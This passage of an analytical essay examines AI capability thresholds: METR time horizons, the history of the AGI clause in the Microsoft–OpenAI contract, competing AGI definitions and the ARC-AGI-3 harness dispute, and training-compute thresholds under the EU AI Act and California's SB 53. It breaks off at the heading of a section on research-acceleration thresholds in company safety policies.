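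Measuring tasks by the time they take humans lets evaluators add harder tasks as models improve, without deciding what each one is worth. But METR's estimates depend on its choice of tasks and its statistics. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. The estimates shifted somewhat, mostly within the earlier margins of error. METR later found a problem in its statistical model. tdko reports that the correction cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, while 80% horizons rose slightly. The correction alone would have moved the model back below a threshold set at a 50% horizon of 14 hours.

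A time horizon also can't be used on its own to work out what share of work AI can do, because that share depends on how long the tasks in real jobs are. Most of the tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* take people between one and ten hours. If METR's software tasks were typical of all work, an AI with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes would succeed at least half the time on most of those tasks, but at least 80% of the time on very few of them.

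## Artificial general intelligence as a contract term and as an announcement

Unlike an AI model's time horizon, "artificial general intelligence" doesn't come with tasks and statistics that people who disagree can compare. Yet for almost seven years the term helped determine who could use and profit from OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's partnership agreement with Microsoft would have limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies first changed the test for AGI, then changed who would decide whether OpenAI had reached it, and finally dropped the condition. Just over four months later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

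### From a mission statement to a contract

The partnership's definition of AGI comes from the charter OpenAI published in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory. The charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Staff and donors only needed a rough idea of what the laboratory was trying to build, so the charter didn't need to set a cut-off or name someone to judge whether a system had met it.

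*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the term entered OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. In July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse.

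The 2019 deal attached a consequence to meeting the definition of AGI and let OpenAI decide when it had been met. It also avoided an argument about whether an investor should own a technology that OpenAI had promised to humanity. Microsoft could have everything short of AGI, and the companies put off the question of where AGI began. The delay mattered little at the time because OpenAI's best model, GPT-2, could only do tasks that take a person about two seconds.

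### The $100 billion test

By 2023, OpenAI had a popular product and Microsoft had much more to lose. Willison quotes a report by The Information about an unpublished agreement the companies made that year. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The 2023 agreement measured AGI by profit instead of performance at work, and it set the threshold that had been missing. OpenAI could no longer announce AGI based on an impressive demonstration and cut off its investors before it had a system capable of repaying them.

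The $100 billion profit test was an odd definition of general intelligence, because Apple and Alphabet have each made roughly that much in a single year without AGI. It was also less precise than it looked, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits. The parties to the contract could still have disagreed about how many years to allow and which costs to subtract.

Profit also depends on competitors. Suppose a model costs $20 billion to run and customers would pay up to $150 billion for its work. If only OpenAI has such a model, it could make as much as $130 billion and pass the test. If two rivals sell equally good models, competition might push OpenAI's revenue down to $30 billion and its profit to $10 billion. The model would then fail the test, although it could do the same work.

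### A panel, then fixed dates

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until then, OpenAI's board alone had made that decision, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration, which OpenAI could have used to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights.

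The panel addressed that worry because OpenAI could no longer decide by itself whether it had reached AGI. But the announcement didn't name the experts or give them a public test to apply. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the October terms still stood. OpenAI's version of the statement added that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, though outsiders still couldn't read it.

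The October agreement also left less for the panel to decide. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even for models that came after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. But OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI still stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one.

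On 27 April 2026, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, which doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
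| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers through other cloud companies | Mostly barred until AGI | Allowed |

Fixed dates such as 2030 avoid disputes over what AGI means and who decides whether it has been reached. But they are unrelated to OpenAI's original purpose for the clause, which was to keep the most powerful AI outside an ordinary commercial licence. Microsoft will now have its licence through 2032, whether AI stalls or transforms the world economy before then.

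### Declaring AGI without a test

OpenAI could use the term AGI freely once no money depended on it. When reporters asked Greg Brockman in September 2026 whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel and could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

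Brockman said "I think we're there" but gave no test that others could apply. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

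Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded and posted "AGI has arrived" on social media a few days after Astra's release. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. It was Huang's second such declaration that year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents the first time.

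The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The benchmark scores it lists match the ones in OpenAI's launch post. Three other details need correcting or qualifying:

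- **The quotation.** The comparison quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and links to the Stratechery interview, which doesn't contain that line. He did say something very similar to reporters, as Constantin records.
- **The human comparison.** It reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's games. This is true only of the test setup in which Astra scored close to 100%.
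- **Results from other models.** The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting Astra with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, which still awaited independent scrutiny, and Astra only formalised and verified it. But for the Turing test, the AGI Society's own table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

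### Astra and the charter

The definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter tends to change when people repeat it. The charter describes AI that can "outperform" humans at "most economically valuable work." Fortune's 2025 article changed this to most economically valuable cognitive tasks, which leaves out physical work. Forlini, writing for the same magazine a year later, changed it to all economically valuable work. Both also replaced "outperform" with performing at least as well as people. An AI could easily meet one of these three versions and fail the others.

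Cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of American workers, according to Korinek and colleagues. If every job counts equally, an AI that could do no physical work would have to outperform people at about 80% of cognitive work to cover half of all work. Their estimate of the share within AI's reach shortly before Astra was only about 22%.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark would help here because it compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals on tasks from dozens of occupations. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also treats the missing result as a reason for doubt.

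The results that OpenAI did publish are impressive, but they don't show that Astra meets the charter's definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work on which its predecessor scored 18.1%, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. The post gives no human scores for either test, so readers can't tell whether Astra outperforms people. If physical work counts, Astra probably doesn't meet the definition.

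Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raises a more basic objection to the charter by asking why economic value should define general intelligence at all. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so the definition leaves out much care work and ethical judgement.

### Levels instead of a single line

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. It rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. A system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example,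 counts as a virtuoso narrow system.

Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI, so on their scale a weak form of AGI existed three years before Astra. They thought competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by the term. A competent AGI must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

Astra has a good claim to be competent AGI. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games without instructions. But two careful people could still place it at different levels, because Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks to test or what proportion a system must master, and most of Astra's benchmarks don't include scores for skilled adults.

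The consultancy Forrester also uses the phrase "competent AGI", but for something much easier to achieve. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges Astra by criteria that Forrester published in August 2025. Competent AGI is the first of Forrester's four stages. To qualify, a system must work effectively within one domain under close supervision, and must also build tools, collaborate and learn. Forrester concluded that Astra had only just reached this stage.

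Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria a year in advance, but a system that works in one domain under supervision would not usually be called "general". Forrester also mixes up two test setups in part of its evidence. It writes that Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own test setup and wrote software tools as it played. According to ARC Prize, Astra built those tools in a different setup that let it run code. The foundation says this second setup tests the model and its tools together.

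### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, is more specific. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researchers measure this using a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, dividing cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. Each ability's points are divided among its parts. In general knowledge, for example, two points each go to common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

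| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Because each ability has a maximum score, exceptional strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so Astra's much stronger mathematics would add nothing to its total. This suits a definition based on an educated adult, since hardly any educated adults can solve research problems. But the total therefore leaves out some of the most important progress of 2026.

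The equal weights behind the total are a convention, and GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it could do 57% of what people do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no ability to store long-term memories, which would leave it with something like amnesia.

That warning applies to Astra. Forrester notes that the model loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. If Astra scores zero for storing memories, its total can't exceed 90%, however well it does on everything else. Astra can partly make up for this by keeping notes in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and searching its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that he doesn't mind whether a system remembers by changing its internal parameters or by writing things down, as long as it learns and adapts.

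Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, and treat such workarounds as hiding a missing ability. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A customer cares whether the assistant remembers last month's instructions, not where it stores them. Someone who wants to know whether an AI could become good at an unfamiliar job over a year has more reason to worry about the workarounds, because some skills that people learn from experience are hard to put into notes.

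### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

A similar disagreement about memory explains why Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 99.9% in the other. ARC Prize, whose test this is, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test therefore counts how many moves an AI needs to work out each game and compares this with a human baseline.

Each setup uses a harness, software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's results in each setup at different levels of OpenAI's reasoning setting.

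| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that Astra scored 34 points more at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The headline is too strong, though, because the harness isn't enough on its own. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same change raised the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. That is a large gain, but the score is still far below Astra's.

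Many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. OpenAI's launch table lists the two scores side by side and mentions Astra's different setup only in a footnote. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but again only with the adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

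OpenAI argues for the adapter on the grounds that its products use the same settings and that a player who forgets its thoughts after every move will play badly. People also keep their thoughts between moves, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with humans. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats every company's model alike. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra has not yet done.

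ARC Prize bases its human baseline on the median number of moves among people who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If the games in the official test are about as hard as the public ones, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness.

None of this would settle whether Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that there may never be a single test for all of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result impressive but not proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are harder to check than in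 a game.

### Why the verdicts spread out

These definitions matter more because AI systems improve very unevenly, as the results in OpenAI's launch post show. Toner imagines AI instead progressing from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, or from a preschooler to a university graduate. A system that improved in this way would meet most definitions of AGI at about the same time.

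| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Someone who defines AGI by scientific computing would see a huge step between the two models, while someone who uses the mixed index would see almost none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on that index, higher than Astra, so it would be strange to set the AGI threshold at Astra if broad ability is what matters.

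People who helped shape the field disagree just as widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because mastering language let them attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had announced its arrival in 2023. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, so today's models don't qualify. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself.

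These three could have used the word with one another for years without noticing that they meant different things. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares this to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can head west, because the routes to San Francisco and San Jose are the same for most of the way. Near the end, the driver needs to know which city to go to. Likewise, "AGI" was specific enough in 2005, when AI systems could sort mail or detect fraud but not both.

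In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft could sign a contract that depended on AGI without defining it exactly. As the technology came closer, they needed an amount of money, then a panel, and eventually a date.

### Dropping the term or making it precise

Toner concludes that people should stop using the term "AGI". She thinks it had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but not at a human level in most ways. In her view, people mostly use it either to predict that the world will change sharply at some point or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the second purpose, they can talk about AI far more capable than today's, or about "superintelligence", which is still far enough away to indicate a direction.

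For the first purpose, Toner recommends naming the development that would cause the change and explaining why. Fully automated AI research could lead to very rapid further progress, while AI as adaptable as people could cause lasting job losses. Her other suggestions are AI that deserves moral consideration and AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips. The last is close to the replacement that Ajeya Cotra proposes. A government would need to prepare for each differently, and it can't tell from the word "AGI" which one to expect.

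One weakness of her advice is that "superintelligence" will probably become as confusing as "AGI" once AI gets close to it. This may already have begun, since Agüera y Arcas says that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Abandoning a word also doesn't remove it from existing laws, contracts and forecasts, which someone still has to interpret.

Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues instead try to make the term precise. A fixed profile of abilities lets people measure GPT-4, GPT-5 and later models in the same way and see which abilities are missing. It also makes AGI harder to announce without evidence. If Huang had claimed a score of 100% on the ten abilities, anyone could have asked for the results.

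But a precise definition only settles arguments among people who accept it. Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. When Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition, but then pointed to a different standard, ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. Forrester complains that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Marcus can consistently use both standards, but it is hard to expect Nvidia to adopt a definition that he doesn't rely on alone.

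The two conclusions can be combined, because a contract or law can drop the term "AGI" and use one of the precise measures instead. A clause that took effect when a model scored 95% on a named test would work equally well whether or not anyone called that model AGI. The clause would also have to specify the harness, since the choice of harness changed Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

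## Training compute as a legal threshold

The European Union and California set legal thresholds using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This unit stays the same as models improve, whereas lawmakers who relied on a test score would have to revise the test and its harness. But developers can now build much more capable AI with the same number of operations, and many more developers can afford that number. A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers over time while missing increasingly capable models. Raising it to cover fewer developers would miss more of those models, and lowering it to include the models would cover even more developers.

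### How to count the operations

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for large language models that use all their parameters on every token:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

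Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out its correction, or six in total. One model the Commission uses as an example has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^22, operations. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

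Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed they actually used. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%. A developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

Deciding which compute to count takes more judgement than calculating the total. The Commission includes compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety tests and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. Every operation counts equally, even though chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers.

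### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class intended for the most advanced models. Providers must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros when the Commission published *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

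Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that a model will meet it. Developers allocate their computing power in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, for instance by using benchmark results to show that the model falls well short of the leading ones, but it can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

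The European Commission can also classify a general-purpose AI model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision.

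The threshold can change without a new law, because the Act tells the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in its *Article 51*. The National Law Review notes that the EU had by then amended other parts of the Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

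California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's main duties, such as publishing safety practices, apply to developers that also have gross annual revenues above $500 million. When the United States Studies Centre described the new law, it counted only three models that met both conditions.

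### The same number, a more capable model

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year. If the amount falls by a factor of three each year, then after three years a model trained with just under the EU's threshold matches one that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start.

A factor of 3 per year is near the low end of recent estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about 6. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, 60, for developers reaching an ability that someone else has already achieved. The table shows what each rate would mean after three years.

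| Yearly fall in compute needed | A model at 10^25 matches one that first needed | Compute needed to match the first 10^25 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^22 |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six or more each year, a developer could match the first models at the EU's threshold with fewer than 10^23 operations, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a language model as general-purpose.

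The estimates differ so much partly because benchmarks don't stay useful for long and companies rarely publish their training compute. The last column may also be unreliable, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help large models more than small ones. In one comparison that Ho describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations, but 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for much larger models, a developer who reduces the compute also loses part of the efficiency gain. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far below either legal threshold.

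### More and more models above the line

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations dates from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had already used about twice that much. By February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 had used about 46 times the threshold. Both figures are based on estimates from Epoch AI, which had found 33 models above the threshold by about the middle of 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

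California's higher threshold of 10^26 operations will only briefly keep the number of covered models small. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80, depending mostly on investment.

Lawmakers would have to raise a compute threshold as training runs grow if they want it to keep singling out the leading models. If they want it to keep marking the same level of ability, they would instead have to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

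| Purpose of the threshold | Change each year | 10^25 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Single out the leading models | Multiply by 5 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Mark a fixed level of ability | Divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, even on a slow estimate of progress. The AI Act mostly has the first purpose. Its systemic-risk class covers models that match or exceed "the most advanced models", which the Commission doesn't consider a fixed level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on preventing catastrophically dangerous AI, argues for lowering a threshold once developers can train such AI with less compute. Lowering the threshold is better if the concern is, say, help with building a biological weapon, because such help is no less dangerous once better models exist.

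Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany instead wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both and covered only two of the 25 models for which the list gives a number.

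The European Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

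### Compute that the thresholds miss

A developer can also make a model more capable without more training by letting it work longer on each question. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did much better at its highest reasoning setting than with reasoning turned off, although its training compute was the same. Neither legal threshold counts the compute customers use when they run a model, so a model below a threshold that uses a lot of compute on each question may outperform one above it that has to answer immediately.

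*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Training compute has also become a less reliable way to rank models, even those from the same company. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to the title of an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

Another gap comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, a developer could distil a model trained with 10^26 operations into one that took 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. The ratio may be less favourable for today's models, which do far more than DistilBERT did.

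When a small model is trained on a large model's outputs, the European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the large model. They count the compute used to generate the outputs if those aren't public, but this adds little. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters could generate a trillion tokens with about 2 × 10^23 operations, which is 2% of the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could still place the small model in the systemic-risk class by a separate decision, if it knew the model existed.

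### Why regulators still count compute

Unlike a test of ability, a compute threshold can be applied before a model exists, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use. A regulator can therefore ask about safety plans and security while there is still time to change them. A definition based on impact would apply too late for that.

Training compute is also easy to calculate from the developer's records, but much harder for outsiders to estimate. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, and in its own checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check, it estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The threshold therefore works only if developers have to report their compute and regulators can inspect the records.

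Supporters of compute thresholds don't regard them as a measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends using it as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, while basing high-stakes decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, on other evidence. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats what a threshold is used for as central, and acknowledges the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

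Using a compute threshold as a filter also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can do the largest training runs, and each does only one or two a year. This argument weakens as more models cross a fixed threshold.

The defence is convincing for models built at about the same time, because developers then have similar methods and more compute usually means more ability, but it is much less convincing for models built several years apart. A threshold set too high may let a dangerous model escape scrutiny entirely, which is worse than making the developer of a harmless model do some paperwork and argue its case to the Commission. For a first filter, it is therefore safer to set the threshold too low than too high, as long as the regulator has enough staff to deal with the extra models.

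### Four ways to repair a compute threshold

The simplest fix is to revise the figure on a schedule. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done this. According to the California Assembly, the bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and a state agency would have set the number of operations from 2027. The European Commission has a similar power but no deadline for using it, and the 2023 figure is still in place. A schedule would at least force a decision, though the agency would still need to know whether the threshold was meant to track the leading models or a fixed level of ability.

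The bill's cost condition would also have made some of the adjustment automatically. As computing became cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million, and the law would no longer have covered the model. This helps keep the list of covered models short, but it exempts models because they are cheap to train, which also makes them easier for others to copy.

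Another option is to set the threshold relative to the leading models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* classes a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute at release. A law might instead cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In Epoch AI's median projection, 11 notable models released in 2030 would meet that condition, far fewer than the total above 10^26.

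A threshold set relative to other models' training compute still identifies the largest models as compute grows, but developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which is often secret. A company could also escape the rules because a competitor trained a much larger model, even though the company's own model was as dangerous as before. A relative threshold is therefore more useful to a regulator for studying the newest models than for controlling a particular danger.

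Lawmakers could also add a capability test. Evaluators would have to examine models above a compute threshold, and the duties that applied would depend on the results. The AI Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the compute figure, but work on the systemic-risk criteria was among the items the Commission gave lower priority in 2026. Some companies' safety policies already use capability thresholds, including ones based on how much AI speeds up research. Tests can catch a distilled model that the compute figure misses, but only if someone has a reason to test it. Lawmakers could require this testing by setting a low compute threshold or by covering every model distilled from one above the threshold.

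The remaining fix is to apply the rules to developers instead of individual models. If a company had to manage the risks of everything it built, it couldn't avoid its duties by distilling a large model into a small one or by moving compute from training to use. SB 53 does this only partly, because its revenue condition applies only to developers that have also trained a model above 10^26 operations. Revenue is also a poor measure of technical ability. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train one of the world's most capable models and still earn less than $500 million. Spending on AI research would be a better measure, although another company that distilled the laboratory's model cheaply would still fall outside the rules.

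All four repairs assume that training a dangerous model takes enough computing power for a regulator to notice. *The Closing Window* warns that governance based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one. A chip that performed 10^14 operations a second would complete about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling tenfold a year, a year's run on such a chip would be enough to reproduce the abilities of a model trained with 10^25 operations about three and a half years after that model first appeared. The evidence that small models benefit less from new methods suggests it would take longer.

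## Faster AI research as a threshold in company safety policies

The estimate that one consumer chip could reproduce the abilities of a model trained with 10^25 operations after about three and a half years assumes that better training methods keep cutting the compute needed tenfold a year. If AI helped researchers improve those methods twice as fast, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold a year, and the wait would be under two years. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included thresholds for the speed of AI research in their safety policies, partly because faster research leaves less time to prepare for every other danger.

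A threshold based on pace also stays usable longer than one based on a test score. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a threshold set at 100 hours would need new tasks. Evaluators who compare today's pace with a past one can replace old tests with harder ones, as long as enough models take both sets. But pace doesn't measure how capable AI is. A company could build a very dangerous model at its usual speed, so both policies also have thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

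### What Anthropic and OpenAI count as acceleration

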